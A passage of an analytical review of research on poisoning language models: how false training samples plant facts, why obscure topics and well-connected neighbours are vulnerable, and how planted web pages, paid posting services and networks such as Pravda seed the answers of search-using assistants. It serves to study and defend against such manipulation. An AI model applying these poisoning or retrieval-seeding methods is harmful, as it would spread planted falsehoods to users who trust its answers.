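Peng and colleagues explain the effect of false samples with the same picture of memory that underlies ROME, in which a matrix W turns a key k (the subject) into a value (what the model has stored about it). One training step on a false sample with planted value v\* changes the output for that key by

γ‖k‖² × (v\* − Wk)

where γ is the size of the step. Each sample closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the planted value. If that fraction is 1%, then 200 samples that all contain the same error close 87% of the distance. Samples with different errors pull in different directions and largely cancel out.

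In experiments with 99 clean samples for every corrupted one, samples with one consistent error did 32.8% more damage than samples with random errors in several places when the topic was famous, and 65.4% more when it was obscure.

But the formula has no term for fame. It closes the same fraction of the distance for Nvidia as for Lattice, so something else has to explain why Lattice is affected more. Peng and colleagues propose the redundancy and association described earlier, and both could contribute.

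The researchers found that smaller and pruned models were easier to corrupt. This would be expected if training stores a famous topic in several overlapping sets of weights, because these models should have fewer spare sets.

However, those results would look much the same if smaller models knew the facts less well. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had stored far fewer facts than the largest. Model size also mattered more for obscure topics, which is odd on the redundancy account because famous topics are the ones that supposedly have spare copies to lose. Peng and colleagues take the result to mean that extra capacity helps obscure topics most, but the opposite result would have fitted the redundancy account at least as well. They did not locate any spare copies in the weights.

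The association explanation is that a famous topic's links to others, such as Nvidia's to AMD, help the model recover the right answer. To test this, the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of false samples about a famous topic and a related one. If related topics help to protect Nvidia, corrupting AMD as well should weaken that protection. Errors about the famous topic rose 26.1% more than when they targeted it alone, and 23.5% more than when they added false samples about something unrelated, such as pandas. Adding an obscure related topic, such as Lattice, had an intermediate effect. There was no such increase when the target was obscure.

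This is better evidence than the size and pruning results, because weaker knowledge in general would not explain why AMD matters more than pandas. However, the effect is modest, and damage can also spread between linked topics.

The researchers also compared attention patterns, which show how a model relates the words in a passage. In eight of ten cases, the pattern for a related famous topic was closer to the famous topic's pattern than to the obscure topic's. This supports the claim that famous topics have denser links, but not the claim that those links protect them.

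### Weaknesses of the comparison

The main weakness is that Peng and colleagues sorted topics by page views and searches instead of counting training documents. Nvidia is more famous than Lattice, but comparing them doesn't show how vulnerability changes as the number of documents rises from 10 to 100 or 1,000. An auditor could use the comparison to rank topics roughly, but not to set a cut-off on a density map.

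The score also counts every wrong answer, including ones that the false training did not plant. This could greatly affect the size of the gap, since Churina and colleagues found that many answers matched neither the truth nor the planted falsehood. Suppose that planted answers made up 30 points of the rise on both kinds of topic in Peng and colleagues' results. Other wrong answers would then account for the remaining rise of about 5 points on famous topics and 24 on obscure ones, and so for the whole difference between them. In that case, obscure topics would still be easier targets for a manipulator who only wants to spread doubt, but not for one who wants the model to give a particular answer.

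Differences in starting error rates, however, may make the published gap smaller than the real one, because a model that already gets many questions wrong has less room to get worse. If the model started with 10% errors on famous topics and 40% on obscure ones, its error rates could rise by at most 90 and 60 points. The measured rises would then mean that it lost 39% of its right answers on famous topics and 89% on obscure ones. But the model was probably never sure of some of the answers it lost on obscure topics, and losing those is not the same as overwriting a firm belief.

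Ten pairs is also a small sample. The average difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but repeating the training on the same topics mainly makes the result for those topics more precise. If the obscure topic did worse in all ten pairs, chance would produce a result at least that one-sided about once in 500 tries, but if it did worse in only eight, the figure would be about once in nine.

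The design also does not control for plausibility. Before the false training, the model probably gave the planted year for Lattice a higher probability than the one for Nvidia. More plausible falsehoods are easier to train into a model, so this could explain part of the gap. The difference in plausibility would still be an effect of scarce text, but an auditor could measure it from the model's probabilities without counting documents.

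Peng and colleagues tested recall shortly after training, with questions close to those in the training samples. They leave open whether the false details affect reasoning or survive further training. Their results are good evidence that false training disturbs recall of obscure topics more than well-known ones, but weaker evidence that it causes more lasting changes in beliefs about obscure topics.

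### Well-known facts that changed anyway

Churina and colleagues drew many of their 52 facts from a published list of general-knowledge questions and paired each fact with a believable wrong answer. They trained their models on passages in which the striped relative of the horse is the okapi and hockey players hit a ball. The passages imitated social media, wikis, news reports, forums and academic writing. They tested the models with ten question formats.

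Most answers matched the planted ones when nearly all the text was false. An earlier version of the paper reported higher rates of planted answers, including 21% to 28% with 10% false text, compared with 5% to 9% in the current version, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

The same few questions kept appearing at the top of the researchers' reliability rankings, and another few at the bottom, across model sizes, shares of false text and training settings. Nearly all the facts were well known, so fame can't explain most of the differences in reliability. The plausibility of the wrong answers might, but the researchers did not test this.

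In one case, the true answer seemed to survive inside the model. The researchers estimated which answer each layer favoured by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activity. Asked for the fastest land animal, a model trained on many false passages still favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" through its first 24 layers, then switched to "tiger" around layer 28. This is roughly what one would expect if false training damaged only some of the stored information. But averaged over all the questions, the middle layers did not clearly favour the true or the false answer.

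The training was heavy enough to damage the models in other ways. Early in training, a model could fluently defend a planted answer, for example by claiming that helium's atomic number is 4 because its nucleus has four protons (it has two). Later it kept the planted answers, but its explanations broke down into repetition. In the 3-billion-parameter model, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41 on average.

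Churina and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag loss mainly to the false text. Their control makes this doubtful for the 3-billion-parameter model, because training it on text without planted falsehoods eventually lowered the score by 0.15 to 0.17, about as much as the false text did. Heavy retraining can therefore disturb a model whether or not the text is true, and a model whose belief in a well-known fact changes under such conditions might keep that belief if an ordinary training set included a few hundred false documents.

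Tian and Rizoiu changed models' beliefs about famous facts with fewer false statements, 1,000 per country in their main experiment. In single runs with a different training set-up, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model preferred all 12 false capitals after training on each false statement 128 times.

Pretraining seems to have done little to protect the true capitals on these direct tests. For the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the new training text also contained 465 true statements for each targeted country. In the smallest model, the planted capital received an average of 17% of the two capitals' combined score with 100 false statements per country, and 61% with 1,000. The ratio model predicts 18% and 68% when applied only to the new text. Counting the many web pages that name Paris as the capital of France would bring both predictions close to zero.

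At 1,000 statements per country, however, false documents made up about 35% of the tokens, far more than in the diluted tests by Peng and colleagues. Tian and Rizoiu also did not include obscure facts for comparison. Their result shows that false training can change a model's beliefs about well-known facts, but not that these beliefs are as easy to change as beliefs about obscure facts.

### Why the false capitals rarely won the guessing game

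The false capitals had much less effect on decisions in the guessing game described earlier, where a program uses a model's answers to pick a capital from eight cities. The program asks seven yes-or-no questions, each about a group of four cities. The model never sees the full list, and the program follows a fixed rule, so the program's choices can change only if the model's answers change.

The program compares the seven answers with the correct pattern for each city and picks the city with the fewest mismatches. The correct answers for any two cities differ on exactly four questions. The patterns for Paris and Berlin might look like this.

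| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer if the capital is Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Right answer if the capital is Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

If the model answers question 1 as though the capital were Berlin and the rest as though it were Paris, its answers have one mismatch with Paris and three with Berlin, so the program picks Paris. If its answers favour Berlin on questions 1, 2 and 5, the program picks Berlin. If they favour Berlin on only questions 1 and 2, the two cities tie, possibly with a third, and the program uses the model's probabilities to break the tie.

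A model that used the planted capital consistently would lead the program to Berlin every time, but none of the eight models came close to doing so. The table compares each model after training on false statements with the same model after training on matching true ones.

| Model | Prefers planted capital when asked directly | Program picks planted capital, after true / false training | Program picks true capital, after true / false training |
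|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% / 5.6% | 88.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% / 6.8% | 84.7% / 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |
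| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

False training raised the share of planted choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that the direct test records which capital scores higher, but not by how much. In the smallest model, a planted capital with 61% of the combined score counts as a complete win. With 500 false statements per country, the true and planted capitals had nearly equal scores. Where the true capital still scored higher, its lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, and where the planted capital scored higher, it led by only 0.30.

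Most of the remaining gap comes from the change of task. When the smallest model chose from a list of eight cities, it still picked the planted capital 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the planted side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after true training. The false statements had trained it to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is", and that training only partly carried over to questions about groups of cities.

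The rule for picking a city reduces the number further. If the model favours Berlin on each separating question with a probability of 42.4%, and the answers are independent, it will favour Berlin on at least three of the four questions about 21% of the time. If the probability is 28%, as it is after true training, this will happen about 7% of the time. These figures are close to the observed 21.3% and 6.9%, although the calculation ignores ties and third cities.

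The rate of planted choices understates the damage, because a mixture of answers that fit Paris and Berlin can match a third city best. In Gemma-2-9B, planted choices rose by 10.3 points, but accuracy fell by 26.4 points. Counting all errors, as Peng and colleagues did, would include the whole loss but wouldn't show where it came from.

A planted fact can also have more effect on a later answer when the model states that fact first. Tian and Rizoiu asked 1.5-billion-parameter models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. One falsely trained model gave the euro when asked only for the currency of France's capital, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then "Pound Sterling". Across 231 questions about the targeted countries, the falsely trained models gave the planted city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once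 when they did not. A model can recall that France uses the euro without using its capital, so the direct answers don't prove that it had rejected the falsehood.

The guessing game could test redundancy and association better than error rates do. If a famous fact has several stored copies or many links to other facts, some of them should still push the yes-or-no answers towards the truth after the direct answer has changed. An obscure fact would have fewer copies or links to do this, so a planted founding year for Lattice should affect the program's choices more often than one for Nvidia. Tian and Rizoiu used only capitals, but the same game would work with founding years if the model could play it well for both companies before the false training.

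## Damage that spreads from one changed fact to others

Training a model on false text can also change its answers about facts the text never mentions. A model trained to give Berlin as the capital of France might start making mistakes about French rivers or German football clubs. These other facts are bystanders, and the harm to them is collateral damage. Bystanders linked to well-known entities seem to be damaged most, which is the strongest evidence against a simple sparsity rule.

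### Changing one fact and retesting its neighbours

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang and colleagues built FACTPROP, a graph of 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers kept those they could verify in Wikidata. Facts are one link apart if they share an entity. The graph includes only questions with one clear answer, so it leaves out facts such as the names of people's children.

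For each test, the researchers fine-tuned a model to replace one fact with a falsehood, such as Lyon being the capital of France. The training set contained 150 questions and answers that taught the falsehood and 500 on distant or unrelated subjects, meant to keep the rest of the model's knowledge stable. They then retested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, using the same wording as before.

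The flip rate is the share of previously right answers that became wrong. Suppose a model gets 20 of 30 neighbouring facts right before the change and gets seven of those 20 wrong afterwards. The flip rate is 7/20, or 35%, because the ten facts it got wrong beforehand don't count. If 12 of the 20 facts have highly connected answers and five of those flip, the rate for that group is 42%. Two of the other eight flip, so their rate is 25%.

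Across about 139,000 retests, 36% of right answers flipped. The rate was 21% for Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), and for the Qwen models it was 38% at 2 billion parameters, 52% at 9 billion and 34% at 27 billion. In all four models, facts with highly connected answers flipped more often than the rest, even when the changed fact had an obscure answer. Confusion between similar names explained little of this, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names flipped 64% of the time but made up less than 1% of all pairs.

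Zhang and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that changing a popular fact does wider damage than changing a rare one. The pattern was clearest in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and noisier in the others. In a separate experiment on the Qwen model, the average flip rate was lower after changes to popular facts (80.5%) than after changes to rare ones (85.1%). Rare facts have few immediate neighbours, so their figures at one link are unreliable, but the averages without that distance are still 77.9% and 81.4%. Each group contained only ten changed facts, so neither result settles the matter.

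### Popular answers and rarely stated facts

Popularity here is the number of facts in the graph that point to the answer, not the number of documents that state the fact. It is only loosely related to how often people write about the answer. Its rank correlation with how often an entity's name appeared in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles was 0.31, and its rank correlation with page views was 0.24. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 facts pointing to them but appeared only once in that sample. So the experiment can't show that facts that appear more often in training text are more fragile.

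Lucky guesses could explain part of the pattern. A model that has never read where a small software company is based may guess the United States and be right. Zhang and colleagues counted a fact as known after a single right answer, so they would have included this guess. Guesses are more likely to be right when the answer is common, and they probably flip easily because no stored fact supports them. Asking each question in several wordings would have removed many of the lucky guesses.

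Leaving out facts that the model already got wrong also changes what the flip rate measures. For example, a model might start out getting 20 of 100 obscure facts and 80 of 100 famous facts right, then switch to wrong answers on four of the obscure facts and 24 of the famous ones. The flip rate is higher for the famous facts, at 30% against 20%, but the model now gets 84 of the obscure facts wrong and only 44 of the famous ones. The few obscure facts it got right at the start may also have been unusually well covered or easy to learn.

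The flip rates are high throughout, so it is unclear whether the damage travels along links. In the separate experiment on the 9-billion-parameter model, the rate was 94% one link away and still 75% at five links. By contrast, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight methods for making a model forget a topic and found that the damage was largest on closely related topics and faded with distance. When Zhang and colleagues made 100 changes at once, using false facts from CounterFact, the same Qwen model lost 90% of its right answers about entities that appeared in none of the changes. Much of the damage may therefore be a general disturbance from the training. The researchers included 50 unrelated questions to check for this but do not report the scores.

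Some flips may also be sensible. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out that a model told that Rome is in France should also conclude that the Colosseum is in France. It predicts that changes to popular entities will have more such consequences. A flip rate counts these sensible flips as errors, though flips five links away are unlikely to be of this kind.

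### From Nvidia to AMD

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on false articles about famous and obscure topics. By the time errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 percentage points, errors about AMD had risen by about 15. For an obscure target, errors about related topics had risen by less than 7.5 points when errors about the target had risen by about 65. The spillover was more than a third of the damage to the target for Nvidia and less than an eighth for the obscure target.

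When the target was a famous topic, errors rose about 4.2 times as much on related famous topics as on unrelated ones, and about 1.7 times as much as on related obscure topics. Obscure topics were easier to damage directly but were damaged less when the target was a related famous topic. Both results come from the same study, so differences between models or training methods are unlikely to explain the contrast.

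The size of the spillover is less certain. One of the false claims about Nvidia involved AMD's CEO, Lisa Su, so some of the training text may have affected AMD directly. Models also probably answered fewer questions correctly about the obscure bystanders to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) trained small models only on invented facts, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They then used the editing method ROME to delete one fact at a time. In networks of facts where a few entities had very many links, as in the real world, the loss of accuracy across all facts correlated at 0.75 to 0.99 with the number of links the deleted fact's subject had. In networks with more evenly spread links, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.30.

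The losses were tiny, at most about 1.1 percentage points. ROME changes what a model retrieves for a subject, so an edit can disturb every other fact about that subject. Well-connected subjects have more facts to disturb, which may explain the correlation even if each fact is no more fragile than an obscure one.

### Overlap and confidence

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, directly tested what makes facts outside the training set vulnerable to damage. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy showed no such fall when the training set contained only known facts.

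The researchers then taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on other facts by 39 points, whereas learning places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than four. With 10,000 places, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented names became more similar to those of real cities.

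Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the key-value picture of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the two keys overlap. In their approximation, a fact's safety depends on

m / (η√(S/d))

where m is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival before training, η is the size of the training steps and d is the number of dimensions in a key. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Four times as many new facts with the same overlap would double √S, so an old fact would need twice the lead to be equally safe.

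Popularity could raise or lower this ratio. A fact about a well-connected entity may overlap with more of the new facts, which raises S, but a fact that appears often in training text is likely to have a larger lead. The model's results suggest that the lead matters, since facts it had answered correctly under only some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for those it had answered correctly every time. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' main result, because a model doesn't necessarily hold a highly connected answer firmly.

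### Holding a few popular facts in place

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to reduce collateral damage. Their method, popularity anchoring, adds a penalty to the training objective when the model's answer probabilities on a small set of popular facts move away from their original values. These anchor facts share no paths with the neighbourhood of the changed fact. The table shows the flip rates for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with 100 anchors.

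| Facts held in place | One link away | Five links away | Average over five distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Random | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| Rare | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Popular | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Popular anchors worked best on average, and as few as five of them helped. But rare anchors did better than random ones, which is hard to explain if anchors are useful because they are popular. Even with anchors, more than two-thirds of the right answers flipped.

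On two public sets of false facts, popular anchors again gave the lowest flip rates in both models tested, but the size of the benefit varied greatly. With 100 changes from MQuAKE-CF, a set designed to test multi-step questions, popular anchors reduced the flip rate from 89.7% to 41.4% in Qwen and from 9.3% to 6.2% in Gemma. Random anchors raised Gemma's rate to 35.1%.

A similar penalty can work well even if researchers don't select popular facts for it. Kaplan and colleagues penalised changes in the model's answer probabilities on the training examples, and reduced the drop in performance on other facts from about 15 points to two. Repeating old material also helps. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new people quickly erased much of what a model had learned about earlier ones, but including some of the old data partly prevented this. In *Latent Knowledge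 as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, a model that knew the identifiers of 43 gene-related terms before fine-tuning was more likely to forget the ones missing from the training set.

### Surprising facts that last and leak

The new fact also affects how far damage spreads. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted five absurd claims into the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. For comparison, the researchers wrote scrambled versions of the absurd passages and ordinary passages that used the same unusual words.

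After training on 200 reworded versions of an absurd claim, the model still recalled key words 10,000 training steps later, and even ten versions had some lasting effect. It forgot ordinary and scrambled passages much faster. The absurd claims also affected other answers. After training on a claim about mammals from Uranus, the model used the number 79 when completing statements about how fast mammals run and how much DNA they have.

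Five claims are too few to show what makes a falsehood spread to other facts. For *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote 1,320 texts, from plain facts to nonsense, each ending in one of 12 keywords. They trained a model on one text at a time, usually showing it 20 to 40 times. After training on a text that said joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

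They measured the leak on incomplete sentences about the same theme, such as colours, with

priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 in a sentence about sand and from 0.0001 to 0.0002 in one about water, the ratios are 100 and 2, and the score is 51.

The best predictor of this score was the probability the model gave the keyword before it learned the text. Texts tended to leak when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and leaked very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and showing a text three times, 20 training batches apart, was enough to produce it. The pattern also appeared among texts with the same keyword and test sentences, so it cannot be explained entirely by the score being a ratio, which naturally favours words that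 start with a low probability.

Rewriting the texts gave stronger evidence that surprise causes the leak. For example, one text said that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first described them as "bright red-orange", which made "vermilion" less surprising. Such rewrites lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original claims. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes lowered the score even more in PaLM-2, by a median of 96%. Sun and colleagues do not know why the leak occurs or why discarding these changes reduces it. The leak grew as the model memorised the text in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

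These results may explain why the effects of training on false claims about obscure topics spread so little in Peng and colleagues' experiments. A model is likely to assign a false founding year a higher probability for Lattice than for Nvidia, so training on it might also affect other facts less. But Sun and colleagues did not compare famous and obscure subjects, so this is a guess.

### Targets and bystanders

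The risk that a fact will be changed directly differs from the risk that it will be damaged when another fact is changed. A fact is easier to change directly when the falsehood is plausible and when the model has only a weak preference for the truth, which is more common where training text is scarce. The risk of indirect damage depends more on how much the fact's stored representation overlaps with that of the changed fact, and on how surprising the new text is. Low confidence increases both risks, but a plausible falsehood that is easy to plant may do less damage to other facts than an absurd one.

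A count of training documents is therefore more useful for predicting which facts someone could change on purpose than which others would go wrong as a result. If an auditor finds a planted falsehood about Nvidia, it makes sense to retest the model on AMD and other well-known chip companies. Retesting related topics is a lower priority after a planted falsehood about Lattice. Some facts may face both risks. Few documents may mention which country a small French village is in, which would make that fact easy to change on purpose. Because the answer, France, is connected to many other facts, the same fact could also be likely to go wrong when someone changes a different one.

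## False pages on topics the web barely covers

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so a user who asks when Lattice was founded may get the year from a page that someone published that morning. A manipulator no longer has to get false text into the training data to change the answer. Scarcity still matters, but now it matters among the pages a search can find as well as in the training data.

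Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described this problem for search engines in their 2019 report *Data Voids*. A data void is a topic on which the searchable web has little or no reliable text. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots that search the web. A void doesn't produce falsehoods by itself, but when reliable pages are missing, a chatbot has to use whatever it finds.

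### From a question to an answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI search assistant usually answers a question. The assistant rewrites the question as search terms, and a search engine returns candidate pages. A ranking program scores these pages for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes an answer from the passages that score best. Users of an ordinary search engine can compare the links it lists, but an assistant gives them a single answer. *GEOHunter* (2026) points out that the content of this answer depends on which pages the assistant retrieved.

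Suppose someone publishes a page that gives 1990 as Nvidia's founding year. Many pages give 1993, and the false one has to outrank most of them to be selected. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT cited an average of about 13 pages per question in March 2026. Even if the false page were among them, the other dozen would probably contradict it.

A false page about a small toolmaker may be the only page online that gives the company's founding year. Ranking mostly compares pages with one another, so this page is likely to come first when someone asks for the year. The model then receives one year and nothing that contradicts it. It probably has little stored knowledge of the company, and models often accept false statements in the prompt even when those statements contradict what they learned in training. Unless the ranking program rejects the page as unreliable or the model declines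 to answer, that page determines the model's answer.

### An invented protocol, an opinion and a keyboard

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether content from planted web pages appears in the answers of ten live assistants. Four of them (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve the English-language web, and the other six (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao) mainly serve the Chinese-language web.

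The researchers wrote about three topics. The first was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced a problem in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was an invented split keyboard. The third was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added a made-up statistic. Before publishing, they checked that the assistants had no information about the concept, the keyboard or the statistic.

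In April 2026, they posted one article on each topic to nine sites that the assistants often cited and that let ordinary users publish, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. They then asked every assistant five questions about each topic daily for a week and collected 1,004 answers. The table counts answers from the day an assistant first cited one of the articles on that topic.

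| Topic | Assistants that cited a planted article | Answers that cited one | Answers that contained a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) reported for Search Engine Journal that all four English-language assistants cited the invented concept. Of the four, only Perplexity cited an article on the debate, and none cited one on the keyboard.

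The percentages exclude assistants that never cited the articles, so they overstate how often articles on the less successful topics were cited. If the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the topics, about 39% of all answers on the concept cited a planted article, compared with 9% on the keyboard and 5% on the debate.

The sparsity hypothesis predicts the difference between the concept and the debate, since assistants had plenty of other pages to cite about programmers' jobs and none about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. But the keyboard was just as new to the web as the concept, and it did much worse. This is probably because the questions were about choosing a keyboard, which existing pages about other keyboards can answer. A question like "Which keyboard is best for sore wrists?" has thousands of other sources, even if one particular keyboard is new. Whether there is a void therefore depends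 on the question as well as the subject.

A follow-up test on ten more invented subjects somewhat supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues posted three articles about each subject, and assistants cited them in 680 of 2,100 answers. Citation rates were about 23% for a smart door latch and a toy, and averaged about 40% for seven other subjects, including a bookshop, a theme park and a television show. Assistants never cited the articles about the remaining subject, a scented storage box, apparently because they misread its name.

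This experiment is close to a controlled test of the hypothesis on live systems, but its main comparison has only one topic of each kind. Liu and colleagues also warn that novelty, competition from other pages and the purpose of the questions varied together. Because none of the articles contradicted a well-documented fact, the experiment shows how easily new text enters an answer but doesn't test how easily it displaces a true claim. A closer test would plant false founding years for both Nvidia and Lattice on the same sites.

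A citation also doesn't mean that the assistant repeated the claim. After Perplexity began citing the articles on the concept, it cited them in 13 of 35 answers but never included a planted detail. Doubao included a planted detail in 23 of 35 answers. The researchers did not judge whether the answers endorsed these details.

### Where the page appears

The choice of site mattered more than the number of pages. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five little-visited destinations and put one of each pair on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. The other sites needed at least 20 articles before an assistant used one. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 articles had no effect within a week.

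More articles on the same site increased citations, but not in proportion to the number of articles. One article on Sohu produced 24 citations across the ten assistants, two produced 61, and 20 produced 128. Each number of articles was tested with a different invented subject, so the comparison is rough.

Publishing on the favoured sites is often easy. The researchers tried to join 22 of them, and 15 had low or moderate barriers to both opening an account and posting. Companies also sell this as a service called generative engine optimization. For $14, one vendor placed 13 posts about an invented imaging technique on five sites within 28 minutes of payment. Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details within an hour of the last delivery. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

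A false page can keep affecting a model's answers after it is removed. The researchers deleted their original articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing those about the invented concept four days later.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of possible manipulation through search involves Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: an "innocent" one that asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one that assumed it was true, and a "malign" one that tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation.

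Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, in July 2024, 32% of answers repeated false claims from a different Russian operation.

NewsGuard concludes that the Pravda network is deliberately seeding chatbots. Its strongest evidence is that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had almost no human readers. One of Pravda's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The French agency Viginum also found that the network used techniques to raise its pages in search results.

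Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) in April 2025 with 13 yes-or-no questions. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The links followed the pattern that data voids would produce.

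| Type of question | Example | Answers that linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that the press has widely debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 0 of 96 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | Did a Ukrainian defence official steal $46 million? | 14 of 160 |
| Narrow claims found in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon run 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia? | 20 of 160 |

Differences in method could explain most of the gap between 34% and 5%. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood or tried to elicit it. For example, six of ten chatbots repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes it easier to answer no. NewsGuard did not report separate rates for its three kinds of prompt, but if chatbots had repeated the claims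 in only 5% of answers to neutral prompts, a rate of about 48% on the others would produce the overall 34%.

NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the later study left out.

The void may also have partly closed between the tests, because coverage of NewsGuard's March 2025 audit gave search engines new pages refuting the claims. When a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally retried two of NewsGuard's prompts that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

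The data-void explanation is also incomplete. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links and Grok gave the other six, so the choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the question. Gemini never linked to Pravda, yet by my calculation it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, so retrieved Pravda pages are unlikely to explain most of the false answers. The chatbots may have fabricated some of them, a possibility Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out.

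The two explanations are also compatible, because seeding is what the network's operators intend and data voids are the conditions in which they succeed. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, makes this connection in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda aims at voids, because it republishes material whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them.

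Neither test measured how training on Pravda's text affects a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the network in Common Crawl, along with text from the Russian broadcaster RT and a pro-Chinese operation. It also reports that a major open model could sometimes reproduce such material almost word for word. That shows the model memorised some of it, but not that it would repeat the claims in answer to an ordinary question.

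Evidence of intent is clearer in other campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published about a hundred pro-Israel reports in nine days in 2026. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the think tank with money from the Israeli government. Since the web already has a great deal of text about Israel, the sparsity hypothesis predicts that these reports would have little effect on answers to broad questions and more on answers to narrow ones.

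### Small brands and copycat shops

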